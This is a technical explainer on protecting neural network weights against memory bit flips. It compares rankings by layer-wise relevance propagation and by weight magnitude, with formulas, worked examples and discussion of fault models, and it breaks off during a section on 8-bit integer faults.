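# Ranking neural network weights by criticality with layer-wise relevance propagation, compared with ranking by magnitude

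## Bit flips in stored weights and why weights are ranked

A trained neural network consists largely of numbers called weights, which the device running the network stores in memory. Occasionally a stored 0 becomes a 1, or a 1 becomes a 0. This error is called a bit flip, and it makes the network compute with a wrong weight until the weight is corrected. Engineers can protect weights against bit flips, but protecting all of them takes a lot of resources, so they rank the weights by how much harm a flip would do and protect those at the top. The simplest ranking puts the weights with the largest magnitude, or absolute value, first. A newer one uses layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides a network's output score backwards, layer by layer, among the parts that produced it.

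### Where flips come from

*Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.8 million weights in the convolution layers (layers that slide one small set of weights across an image) of the driver-assistance system OpenPilot, and 74.3 million in those of Baidu's driving software, Apollo. Such weights are mostly stored in DRAM, a computer's main memory, where cosmic radiation, shrinking transistors and low supply voltage all cause faults.

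Radiation is stronger in space than on the ground. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, report that neural networks already run in spacecraft and particle accelerators, and expect them soon in orbiting data centres. Small satellites use ordinary commercial memory, which typically has no error correction. A single particle can flip a cluster of adjacent bits. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, engineers plan to put a small network on a chip beside the collision point of the Large Hadron Collider, where radiation is 1,000 times that of outer space. Baldi, Campos and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications*, report that this network has about 2,000 weights of six bits each. Its intermediate results last one clock cycle, which is too short for faults in them to matter,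 so the weights are the vulnerable part.

Some bit flips result from running memory at low voltage to save energy. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) used a network trained to tolerate these flips and cut energy use by 20% on a small image task, with less than a 1% loss in accuracy.

Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates one row of memory so rapidly that charge leaks from the row next to it. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) did this on an Nvidia A6000 graphics card with error correction switched off. They obtained only eight flips, but a single flip lowered the accuracy of five image networks by 56% to 80%. Nvidia spent a year presenting error correction as the answer to Rowhammer on graphics cards, but Amir (2026) reports in *Another Rowhammer attack has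 been detected* that GPUThor, a newer attack that threatens the company's workstation cards, casts doubt on that advice.

### What a weight does

A network is built from simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron receives numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products:

$$z_j = b_j + \sum_i a_i w_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation, or output value, of neuron $i$ in the earlier layer; $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from $i$ to $j$; and $b_j$ is a constant called the bias. The neuron then applies a simple function to $z_j$, most commonly ReLU, and passes the result on. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so many activations in a ReLU network are exactly zero for any given input.

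The forward pass is the computation from input to output. During training, a program compares the output with the correct answer and expresses the error as one number, the loss. In the backward pass, it works from the output back to the input and calculates each weight's gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes. Training uses gradients to adjust the weights, but they can also be used afterwards to find which weights the result depends on.

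### How memory holds a weight

The damage from a bit flip depends on the number format. Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, which splits its bits into three fields. By convention, the bits are numbered from 0, starting at the least significant bit.

| Bits | Field | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | Sign, $S$ | 0 for positive, 1 for negative |
| 30 to 23 | Exponent, $E$ | Sets the power of two |
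| 22 to 0 | Fraction, $F$ | Supplies the remaining digits |

For ordinary values, the weight is

$$w = (-1)^S \times 2^{E-127} \times (1 + F/2^{23})$$

For example, the weight 0.75 is 1.5 × 2⁻¹, so its sign bit is 0, its exponent field holds 126, and its fraction field holds half of 2²³. Flipping a fraction bit changes the weight by less than a factor of two, while flipping a high exponent bit can raise or lower it by many orders of magnitude.

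Smaller devices usually quantize weights, storing them as 8-bit integers. Rahaman, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *SANAI*, use a scheme in which each group of weights that feeds one output channel shares a scale $s$, equal to the largest absolute weight in the group divided by 127. The device stores the integer $q = \mathrm{round}(w/s)$ and approximates the weight as $s \times q$. If the largest weight in the group is 0.635, the scale is 0.005, and a weight of 0.15 becomes the integer 30, or 00011110 in binary. The top bit, bit 7, carries the sign. The integer has no exponent, so a flip in bit $j$ changes it by $2^j$ regardless of the weight's size. The scale is a separate floating-point number, and a fault there would disturb the whole group at once. Ma and Bloom assume in their experiments that it is protected.

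### Counting flips and measuring harm

The bit error rate (BER) is the fraction of stored bits that are wrong. *SANAI* treats it as the probability $p$ that each bit flips, independently of the others. *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) uses rates measured on 32 memory arrays on a real chip, where the rate is the fraction of cells that fail. This fraction rises exponentially as the voltage falls.

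*Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI* (Soroush, Shirazi and Raji, 2025) compares LRP with magnitude directly. This Shiraz University study defines its bit-flip rate as the number of flipped bits divided by the total number of weights, whereas the usual definition divides by the total number of bits. With 32-bit weights, the same rate therefore means 32 times as many flips under the usual definition. The study's copy of AlexNet, an image classifier, takes up 242 MB, or roughly 60 million weights, so a rate of 10⁻⁴ means about 6,000 flips under the study's definition and over 190,000 under the usual one.

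To find out what a fault does, engineers cause it themselves in a test copy of the network. This is fault injection, and Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, set out a typical procedure. They run the intact network on a set of test images and record its predictions. Then they corrupt one bit of one weight, run the same images again, compare the two sets of predictions, repair the bit and go on to the next. A fault is "masked" if nothing changes, and "safe" if the confidence in the top prediction shifts by less than 5%. It is "unsafe" if the shift is larger or the prediction itself changes. In their two networks, both with 32-bit floating-point weights, every unsafe fault was in an exponent bit. (Their faults were permanent, with a bit stuck at 0 or 1, but in a weight that the device only reads, a flipped bit has much the same effect until something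 rewrites it.)

This procedure defines a weight's criticality as how much the network's accuracy or loss worsens when a specified fault strikes that weight. The fault must be specified because flipping bit 3 of a weight can be harmless, while flipping bit 30 of the same weight can ruin the network's accuracy.

A weight's criticality depends on the test images as well as on the weight itself and the fault. *Reliability Assessment of Deep Neural Networks and Accelerators Across Design Stages* (Ahmadilivani, Cherezova and colleagues, 2026) found that the choice of inputs could change the measured failure rate of large image networks by up to a factor of ten, both in software and under a real neutron beam. This affects the reliability assessments that industrial standards require for safety-critical uses, such as ISO 26262 for the safety of electronics in road vehicles.

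### Why protection is selective

The traditional defence is triple modular redundancy (TMR), which stores three copies of a value and uses the one that at least two copies share, so a single corrupted copy does no harm. The two extra copies of a 32-bit weight take 8 bytes, a 200% overhead, so Soroush and colleagues' AlexNet would grow from 242 MB to about 726 MB. Baldi and colleagues quote the same overhead for the CERN chip, which must fit its entire encoder into 4 mm² and produce an output every 25 nanoseconds.

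Error-correcting codes use less memory than full copies because they store only a few check bits. The standard code corrects one wrong bit in a memory word, but if two are wrong it only detects the error and the program stops. Schmedding and colleagues point out that stopping the program is a bad outcome in a moving car, and that multi-bit faults are about as common as single-bit ones in recent DRAM. Stronger codes exist, but they call the overhead prohibitive.

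This is the reason for selective protection, which guards only the weights or bits that matter most. It can work only if the harm is concentrated in a small part of the network, and fair evidence suggests that it often is. In *SANAI*, the top 1% of weights by estimated attack damage in ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, were in layers that hold 24.8% of the network. Protecting those layers kept accuracy at 95.0% with 6% of bits in error, and extending protection to the next 8% of weights brought no gain. That result is somewhat optimistic, because Rahaman and colleagues assume that errors occur only in the protected layers. *Implementing Binary Transformers with Approximate Memories* (2026) examines the protection of individual weights in versions of the language model BERT whose weights are a single bit each. With one bit in ten flipped, protecting the most critical 5% of weights almost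 restored the original accuracy of one version. The paper acknowledges that this is an upper limit, because those weights are scattered across the matrix and real hardware cannot easily protect them one at a time.

However, sensitivity is not always concentrated in a few weight bits, and selective protection only makes sense when a network has some redundancy. Baldi and colleagues searched for small, medium and large designs of the CERN network and tested how sensitive each weight bit was. Only 6% of the bits were sensitive in the large, more accurate design, but all of them were in the small one, so no ranking could have found a bit there that was safe to leave unprotected.

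The sensitive parts of a network are not obvious in advance. *A Case for Application-Aware Space Radiation Tolerance in Orbital Computing* (2024) finds them mainly in the first few layers and some middle layers of networks meant for satellites, but the pattern differs for each network. Some designers therefore triplicate whole vulnerable layers. Ranking individual weights allows more selective protection, potentially with less overhead, if the ranking is right.

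### The case for magnitude, and the doubt

Magnitude is the natural first choice for ranking weights. In the sum above, setting $w_{ij}$ to zero changes $z_j$ by $a_i w_{ij}$, so if the activations are similar in size, zeroing the largest weights changes the sum most. Soroush and colleagues give this intuition as the basis of the magnitude method they test against. In their survey *Fault-Tolerant Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2022) likewise report that a network's outputs are usually more sensitive to large weights, which is why some designers train networks with a penalty that keeps weights small.

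Ranking by magnitude is also practical because it needs only the stored weights. An engineer who receives a finished network without any of its data can rank its weights in seconds, and the ranking does not depend on which images someone picks.

A large weight does not always contribute much to its neuron's sum. Suppose one weight is 2.0 and its input activation is nearly always zero, while another weight is 0.1 and its activation is usually 30. Ranking by magnitude puts the first weight higher because it is twenty times larger. But on most inputs it contributes nothing, while the second contributes 3. A fault in the first weight also has no effect on those inputs, as long as the faulty value is finite, because it is multiplied by zero.

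Comparing magnitudes across layers is even less reliable. In a ReLU network, multiplying all the weights and biases feeding a hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights leading out of it by ten leaves the network's output the same for every input. This rescaling changes how the weights in the two layers rank against each other by magnitude, but it leaves the products $a_i w_{ij}$ in the outgoing layer unchanged, which is a reason to prefer a score that takes activations into account.

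In *SANAI*, Rahaman and colleagues rank by magnitude when the flips are random. For deliberate attacks on language models, they switch to a score that multiplies each weight by its gradient, because ranking by magnitude missed some small weight matrices that the attacks target. They scored whole layers rather than single weights, so this supports the doubt about magnitude but doesn't settle it.

A score based on activations also has weaknesses. It requires data, and unrepresentative data will bias it. It also measures what a weight contributes before any bit flips, but a flip can make a weight that contributes almost nothing very large.

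### The question stated exactly

Suppose the budget allows protection for $k$ weights. A ranking $r$ picks its top $k$, which form a set $S_r$. Faults then strike the network at random according to a stated fault model, and protection undoes those that land in $S_r$. The damage that remains is

$$D(r) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(\text{weights with faults outside } S_r)\right] - L(\text{intact weights})$$

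where $L$ is the loss on test data and the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over many random draws of faults. The better ranking is the one with the smaller $D$. Accuracy can take the place of loss, with the sign reversed.

A fault model has to specify the number format, which bits can flip and at what rate, and whether the flips are random or chosen by an attacker. Changing any of these can change which of two rankings works better. A comparison must also let both rankings protect the same number of weights or, failing that, use the same number of extra bytes for protection.

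If flips fall evenly across memory, protecting 1% of the weights prevents about 1% of the flips, whichever weights are chosen. A ranking therefore helps only by identifying the weights in which flips do far more harm than average.

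## Computing a relevance score for every weight

LRP began as a way of explaining single predictions. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) used it to show which pixels of an image had led a classifier to its decision. LRP works backward from the output score to the pixels, assigning a relevance value to every connection in the network. Although an explanation uses only the values that reach the pixels, the values on the connections can be used to rank weights. Each of these depends on both a weight and the activation it multiplies.

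Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021), in *ECQx*, showed how to collect these numbers, which they needed for a compression method that sets unimportant weights to zero. For protection against bit flips, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a calibration set of input samples.
2. Run a sample forward through the intact network and store every activation.
3. Take the output score of one class, normally the correct one, as the starting relevance. Every other class starts at zero.
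4. Work back from the output, dividing each neuron's relevance among the neurons that feed it.
5. Record how much relevance travels along each weight.
6. Repeat this for the other samples and combine the results into one score per weight.
7. Sort the weights by score and protect as many from the top as the budget allows.

The output score here is the raw number for a class, before the network turns its scores into probabilities. The choice of samples and the way the results are added up can both change the ranking.

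### Dividing a neuron's relevance

Suppose neuron $j$ has relevance $R_j$. In the forward pass its sum $z_j$ consisted of the products $a_i w_{ij}$ and a bias. The basic rule gives each input neuron $i$ a share of $R_j$ in proportion to its product:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

This share is known as a message. Neuron $i$ usually feeds several neurons in the next layer, and its own relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from them:

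$$R_i = \sum_j R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

Relevance passes through the ReLU unchanged, and the program then applies the same rule one layer further down.

The products and the bias add up to $z_j$, so the shares add up to 1 and the messages leaving neuron $j$ add up to $R_j$. This is called conservation, and Becking and colleagues compare it to Kirchhoff's laws for electrical circuits, where the current flowing into a junction equals the current flowing out. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) states it for a whole layer by requiring every column of the matrix of shares to sum to 1.

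A bias acts as a weight on an input fixed at 1, so it receives a share of the relevance but has no neuron below it to pass that share to. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, therefore describes the conservation of relevance between the output and the input as approximate in practice.

### From neurons to weights

In an ordinary explanation the messages are only a means of finding $R_i$. Becking and colleagues keep them. In a dense layer, where each weight connects one pair of neurons, the network uses each weight once per sample, and the weight's relevance is simply the message that travels along it:

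$$R_{w_{ij}} = R_{i \leftarrow j}$$

A convolution uses each weight of its filter, as its small set of weights is called, at many positions in the image. If $k$ counts the positions, the weight's relevance is the sum of its messages at all of them:

$$R_{w_{ij}} = \sum_k R^{k}_{i \leftarrow j}$$

VGG-16, an image classifier common in this literature, takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, and its first layer applies each filter once at every pixel. For one image, the relevance of a single weight in that layer is therefore the sum of 50,176 messages, which partly cancel if some are positive and others negative.

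### A small network worked through

The example network has two inputs, two hidden ReLU units, one output and no biases. The inputs are 2 and 0.1. Hidden unit 1 has weights 0.5 and 3, hidden unit 2 has weights 1 and −4, and the output weights are 1 and 0.5.

In the forward pass, hidden unit 1 computes 2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Hidden unit 2 computes 2 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.6. Both sums are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 1.3 × 1 + 1.6 × 0.5 = 2.1.

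The backward pass starts with a relevance of 2.1. The two output weights carried 1.3 and 0.8 of it, so these are the relevances of both the weights and their hidden units. Hidden unit 1's relevance of 1.3 splits in the ratio 1.0 to 0.3, which gives messages of 1.0 and 0.3. Hidden unit 2's inputs contributed 2.0 and −0.4, which sum to 1.6, so its relevance of 0.8 splits into messages of 2.0/1.6 × 0.8 = 1.0 and −0.4/1.6 × 0.8 = −0.2.

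| Connection | Weight | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to hidden unit 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Input 1 to hidden unit 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Input 2 to hidden unit 2 | −4 | −0.2 |
| Hidden unit 1 to output | 1 | 1.3 |
| Hidden unit 2 to output | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Each layer's relevances add up to 2.1. The two weights largest in magnitude, −4 and 3, have the two smallest absolute relevances because both multiply an input of only 0.1. An engineer who could protect only two weights would choose those two if ranking by magnitude. If ranking by relevance, the engineer would choose the output weight of 1 first, then either of the two weights that multiply the large input.

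With a bias in the hidden layer, the relevances of the first-layer weights would no longer add up to the output. If hidden unit 2 had a bias of −0.6, its sum would fall to 1.0 and the output to 1.8. The four first-layer weights would keep the relevances in the table, which add up to 2.1, and the bias would have a relevance of −0.3. Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020) show in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* that, in a plain network, a layer's weight scores plus the scores of all biases from that layer to the output add up exactly to the output score.

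The tenfold rescaling described earlier leaves every relevance in the table unchanged, but it moves both output weights to the bottom of the magnitude ranking.

### The basic rule is weight times gradient

In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives exactly the same result as multiplying each weight by the gradient of the output score. To see why, write $f$ for the output score. The first thing to show is that every neuron's relevance equals its activation times its gradient:

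$$R_j = a_j \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

At the output this holds because the relevance is $f$ itself, and the gradient of $f$ with respect to itself is 1. Now take any neuron $j$ for which it holds. If $z_j$ is positive, the ReLU leaves it unchanged, so $a_j = z_j$ and $R_j / z_j = \partial f / \partial z_j$. If $z_j$ is negative, the activation is zero, and so are the relevance and the gradient. Either way, the basic rule becomes

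$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = a_i w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{ij}}$$

The last step works because $z_j$ changes by $a_i$ for every unit of change in $w_{ij}$. Adding up the messages that reach neuron $i$ gives

$$R_i = a_i \sum_j w_{ij} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = a_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_i}$$

This is the first equation again, one layer closer to the input, so the same argument applies to each earlier layer in turn. It holds for convolutions too, because the gradient of a shared weight is also a sum over all its uses.

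The result holds in the small network. Raising the weight of −4 by a small amount raises hidden unit 2 by 0.1 times that amount. The output rises by half as much as the hidden unit, so the gradient is 0.05. Multiplying the gradient by −4 gives −0.2, as in the table.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove the equivalence for input features and credit two groups with earlier proofs. They also show that it depends on the activation function $g$, because LRP replaces the function's slope with the ratio $g(z)/z$. With ReLU the ratio and the slope are identical. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, equals 0.5 at $z = 0$, so the ratio becomes enormous when $z$ is close to 0. In their experiments with the sigmoid, LRP assigned nearly all the relevance to a few features and failed to give meaningful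 results.

The equivalence makes the basic score easy to compute. Any deep learning library can return the gradient of the class score with respect to every weight, and one multiplication per weight then gives the relevance score. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out that this method also avoids the numerical problems that arise when $z_j$ is close to zero, because it never divides by $z_j$.

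The Taylor score, a standard tool for removing weights from networks, is also weight times gradient, although engineers usually take the gradient of the loss. LRP can therefore differ from a Taylor score only in its other propagation rules and the quantity it starts from. A study that uses the basic rule throughout a ReLU network and starts from the class score is testing a Taylor score computed with the gradient of the class score.

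### Rules that treat negative contributions differently

The basic rule produces noisy scores in deep networks because each score equals weight times gradient, and gradients become noisier with depth, an effect known as gradient shattering. Researchers have proposed several other rules to reduce this noise.

The epsilon rule adds a small number $\varepsilon$ to the size of the denominator:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)} R_j$$

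Positive and negative contributions shrink by the same factor, and the relevance this removes is lost. The loss is greatest for neurons whose contributions are weak or nearly cancel, because their $z_j$ is small compared with $\varepsilon$. Under this rule, rescaling a layer can also change the relevance scores, because a fixed $\varepsilon$ has less effect when the sums are larger.

The gamma rule enlarges positive weights before it computes the shares. With $w^+$ for a weight's positive part (the weight itself if positive, otherwise zero), it is

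$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{i'} a_{i'} (w_{i'j} + \gamma w_{i'j}^+)} R_j$$

Here $i'$ runs over all the inputs of neuron $j$, including the bias. Negative contributions still count, but less and less as $\gamma$ grows.

The alpha-beta rule handles the two kinds of contribution separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left( \alpha \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^+} - \beta \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_{i'} (a_{i'} w_{i'j})^-} \right) R_j$$

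The superscripts pick out the positive and negative parts, and $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Two settings are common. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, negative contributions drop out altogether, which is also what the gamma rule approaches as $\gamma$ goes to infinity. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ they count, though positive ones count for more. (Some papers write the constraint as $\alpha + \beta = 1$ and give $\beta$ the opposite sign.)

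The next table shows the results of applying each rule to the first layer of the small network and the basic rule to the output layer. The value of $\varepsilon$ is far larger than is used in practice, so that its effect is visible.

| Weight | Basic | $\varepsilon = 0.4$ | $\gamma = 1$ | $\alpha = 1, \beta = 0$ | $\alpha = 2, \beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.76 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
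| 3 | 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| −4 | −0.2 | −0.16 | −0.09 | 0 | −0.8 |
| Total | 2.1 | 1.63 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 3.4 |

The weight of −4 ranks last by absolute relevance under most of these rules, but it ranks above the weight of 3 when $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$. That column also breaks conservation. Hidden unit 1 has no negative contributions, so the second fraction is zero divided by zero. If the software treats it as zero, nothing offsets the doubled positive term, and the unit distributes 2.6 although its own relevance is only 1.3.

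The zero in the column for $\beta = 0$ is a more serious problem for ranking weights. Becking and colleagues use $\beta = 1$ for their convolutional layers because parts of a network that contribute only negatively might receive no relevance under $\beta = 0$. The problem is worse for single weights in a ReLU network. Activations are never negative, so in every layer after the first a negative weight can only make a negative or zero contribution, and its relevance is exactly zero for every sample. Trained weights usually cluster around zero, so about half the weights could tie for last place, no matter how harmful a fault in them might be.

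*Pruning by Explaining* (Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues, 2019) uses $\beta = 0$ but avoids this difficulty because it scores whole filters and neurons. A filter normally contains both positive and negative weights, so it still gets a score. Using the same rule to rank individual weights would give a very different result.

Many implementations mix the rules. Becking and colleagues use the epsilon rule in dense layers and the alpha-beta rule in convolutions, while Soroush and colleagues combine the basic, epsilon and gamma rules. Samek and colleagues recommend the basic rule only for simple functions such as the very top layers, the epsilon rule for dense layers near the output, and gamma or alpha-beta for convolutions. They chose these rules for explanation. In a convolutional layer, the positive and negative effects of each pixel are hard to separate, so favoring positive contributions gives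 a more usable picture. A rule that produces clean pictures may still rank weights badly for protection, so these recommendations are only a starting point.

Other kinds of layer need separate treatment. Samek and colleagues treat average pooling, which replaces a patch of activations with their mean, as a linear layer with fixed weights. In max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in a patch, that activation receives all the relevance. Batch normalization rescales each channel by a fixed factor once training is over. Yeom and colleagues merge it into the preceding convolution, because LRP scores otherwise depend on which rule the normalization layer uses. Under the basic rule, merging doesn't change the scores of the convolution's weights, since a weight $c$ times larger has a gradient $c$ times smaller. But it does change their magnitudes, by a different factor in each channel,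 so a magnitude ranking should use the weights as the device stores them.

### The samples and the starting score

Every relevance score depends on the calibration set. *SAFER* (Yvinec, Dapogny and Bailly, 2023) scores weights on 256 unlabelled samples. Without labels, LRP can start from the class the network predicts, which is the usual choice when explaining a decision.

Yeom and colleagues measured how much the choice of samples affects the ranking. They trained small networks with 3,000 hidden neurons on three artificial datasets, scored the neurons using ten samples per class, and repeated this with 50 different draws. The 250 neurons that LRP ranked highest overlapped by 93% to 94% on average between any two draws, compared with only 46% to 51% for a Taylor score. The full LRP rankings agreed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.15, where 1 would mean identical order. The result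 is still encouraging because protection depends on the top of the ranking, but it applies to neurons and to the rule with $\beta = 0$. Rankings of single weights under the basic rule, which is itself a Taylor score of the output, may well be less stable.

The mix of classes in the calibration set also affects the scores. Relevance starts at one class's output, with every other output set to zero, so a weight leading to the "ship" output gets relevance only from samples that start at "ship". If the calibration set has no ships, every such weight scores exactly zero, even though a flip in one of them could make the network classify every image as a ship. A class with ten times as many samples also has roughly ten times the influence on the totals. Using equal numbers of samples per class avoids both problems, but unequal numbers may be better if the device will encounter some classes far more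 often than others.

Relevance is proportional to the quantity LRP starts from, so starting from the class score gives confident predictions more influence. Becking and colleagues consider this sensible because a low score usually means an uncertain decision. Yeom and colleagues start every sample at 1 so that all samples count equally. In the small network, starting at 1 would divide every relevance by 2.1 and leave the order of the weights unchanged, but across many samples it can change the order.

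With the basic rule, starting the relevance at 1 amounts to dividing by the class score, so a score near zero inflates all the relevances and a negative score reverses their signs. Yeom and colleagues' rule assumes a positive class score, and its shares always lie between 0 and 1.

A Taylor score based on the loss weights the samples in almost the opposite way. For the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, the score of a weight in a ReLU network is

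$$w \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, R_w^{(c)}$$

where $R_w^{(c)}$ is the weight's relevance under the basic rule when LRP starts from the score of class $c$, $p_c$ is the probability the network gives that class, and $y_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the multiplier for that class is only −0.001. At a probability of 0.5 it is −0.5, which is 500 times larger. The loss-based score therefore rests mainly on samples the network finds difficult, while LRP started from the class score draws most on those it finds easy. A network tested on its own training images may be so confident that the loss gives almost no signal, whereas the class score still does.

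### Signs and sums

A negative relevance means the weight worked against the chosen class on that sample. Sorting by signed relevance puts such weights at the bottom. The algorithm Soroush and colleagues describe sorts weights in descending order of score and has no step that removes the sign. Becking and colleagues take absolute values, reasoning that a weight that counts against one class can support another or help keep activations in balance. The same reasoning applies to faults, because corrupting a weight that holds back a wrong answer can do as much harm as corrupting one that supports the right answer. Absolute relevance is therefore the safer choice for deciding which weights to protect.

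It matters whether we take absolute values before or after adding up a weight's relevance across pictures. Suppose a weight has a relevance of +0.5 on every picture of a cat and −0.5 on every picture of a dog. With equal numbers of each, the sum is zero, and so is its absolute value. Taking absolute values first gives the weight an average of 0.5, which reflects that the network depends on it for every picture.

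Becking and colleagues take the absolute value after processing a whole batch of samples. This is convenient because deep learning libraries normally return gradients summed over the batch, while taking absolute values for each sample requires separate gradients. But positive and negative relevance can then cancel within a batch, and if a program adds up the absolute results of several batches, the score depends on the batch size. Squaring each sample's relevance before adding prevents cancellation, as taking each sample's absolute value does, but it lets a few extreme samples dominate.

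Neither remedy prevents positive and negative relevance from cancelling within a convolution. The library sums a weight's messages over all image positions before returning a result, so a weight with strong positive relevance in one corner and strong negative relevance in another can still score near zero.

### Ranking within layers or across the network

Conservation affects any ranking that covers the whole network. Each layer's signed relevance adds up to about the same total, so a layer with few weights has more relevance per weight. Tanaka and colleagues prove that when the score is weight times gradient in a simple fully connected network, a layer's average score is inversely proportional to its number of weights. They found the same pattern for related scores, including one based on absolute values, in VGG-19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. In a trained network the pattern is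 only a tendency, because they measured it before training and absolute relevances need not add up to the same total in every layer.

The first convolution of VGG-16 has 1,728 weights and its first dense layer has about 103 million, so the average signed relevance per weight is roughly 59,000 times higher in the convolution. Protecting the entire first layer would use only about 0.13% of a budget that covers 1% of the network's 138 million weights.

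Yeom and colleagues see conservation as an advantage because it keeps the total relevance constant from layer to layer, whatever the layer's size. They conclude that relevance summed over a filter needs no further normalization. Tanaka and colleagues attribute a failure in pruning, the removal of weights from a network, to the same property. When a program removes the lowest-scoring weights all at once, it takes a disproportionate number from the largest layer and can remove that layer completely. The two positions are compatible because a filter's total includes all its weights, while a single weight in a large layer gets only a tiny part of the layer's relevance.

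Favoring small layers does less damage when the ranking is used to protect weights than when it is used to prune them, because protection cannot destroy a layer. The bias may even be partly justified. Each weight in VGG-16's first convolution takes part in 50,176 sums per image, while a weight in the dense layer takes part in one. Multiplying weights by uses gives about 87 million products in the first layer and 103 million in the dense layer, so the average message is about the same size in both. The convolution's weights score higher almost entirely because they are reused, and a flipped bit in one of them would also disturb all 50,176 sums.

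The first dense layer holds about three quarters of VGG-16's weights, so about three quarters of randomly placed flips land in it. A global ranking could leave nearly all of it unprotected. Ranking within layers avoids this. Protecting 1% of each layer would cover 17 weights in the first convolution and about a million in the dense layer. Becking and colleagues scale relevance to between 0 and 1 within each layer, so their scores suit this kind of ranking but are of little use for comparing layers. However, protecting an equal percentage of each layer does not account for differences in sensitivity between layers.

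Magnitude also tends to favour weights in smaller layers. In a VGG-19 trained on small images, Tanaka and colleagues found that the average squared weight in a layer moved during training towards the same inverse relationship with layer size. Comparing a global relevance ranking with a magnitude ranking made within layers would therefore mix the effect of the score with the effect of ranking globally or within layers.

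Skip connections carry activations past some layers, which makes a layer's total relevance harder to predict. The constant total applies to any set of weights that every path from input to output must cross. A bypassed layer does not meet that condition, so it receives only the relevance that flows through it.

Yvinec and colleagues tested how well weight scores can rank whole layers. They trained thousands of small networks on a simple two-class problem, disturbed one layer at a time, and checked whether each score put the layers in exactly the right order of sensitivity. When they set random weights to zero in plain networks, magnitude gave the right order in 25% of cases and weight times gradient in 76%. Both figures represent each layer by its highest-scoring weight, the best of the summaries they tried. Summing the absolute scores over a layer worked worst, because the sum depends on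 the layer's width. Weight times gradient is therefore useful for comparing layers in simple networks, but no score gave satisfactory results on transformers, the design behind current language models.

An engineer can also set each layer's budget by testing the layer's sensitivity directly, and use relevance only to choose weights within the layer.

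## Which faults the scores can predict

A score is useful for protection only if it matches the damage a particular fault does. For a small change in a weight, the damage is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change:

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w$$

Here $\Delta w$ is the faulty weight minus the intact one, and the class score $f$ can replace the loss $L$. The estimate is first-order, so it ignores the curvature of the loss.

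The gradient depends on the network and the data, while the change in a weight, $\Delta w$, depends only on the weight's stored value and the bit that flips. A score can therefore rank weights well for one fault and badly for another.

Attack designers already use this product. *SBFA* (2025), a method for finding the single most harmful bit in a language model, multiplies a weight's absolute gradient by the largest change that one bit flip can make while keeping the weight within its layer's normal range. *TFL* (2026) uses the same score and limit, partly because extreme weights can cause runtime errors.

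In a ReLU network, the class score changes linearly with any one weight until the change switches a ReLU on or off or alters which activation a max-pooling layer selects. The estimate is exact for the class score up to that point, but the error can be large beyond it.

### Deletion and sign flips

Deleting a weight $w$ changes it by $-w$, so the estimated damage is the weight times its gradient. The Taylor score (for the loss) and relevance under the basic rule (for the class score) are therefore the right first-order scores for deletion. Flipping the weight's sign changes it by $-2w$, which doubles every estimate without changing the ranking.

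Magnitude omits the gradient, so it gives the right order only if the gradients are all about the same size. The other LRP rules give scores that don't equal weight times gradient, and the estimate is no reason to prefer them. With $\beta = 0$, for example, the weight of −4 in the small network has a relevance of zero, although deleting it raises the output by 0.2.

### Flips in 8-bit integers

In two's complement, the usual signed format, the top bit of an 8-bit integer counts as −128. Flipping it subtracts 128 from a positive integer or zero and adds 128 to a negative one. With the scale of 0.005 used earlier, the weight shifts by 0.64, slightly more than the largest weight in the group. A weight of 0.15, stored as 30, becomes −0.49, stored as −98, and a weight of zero becomes −0.64.

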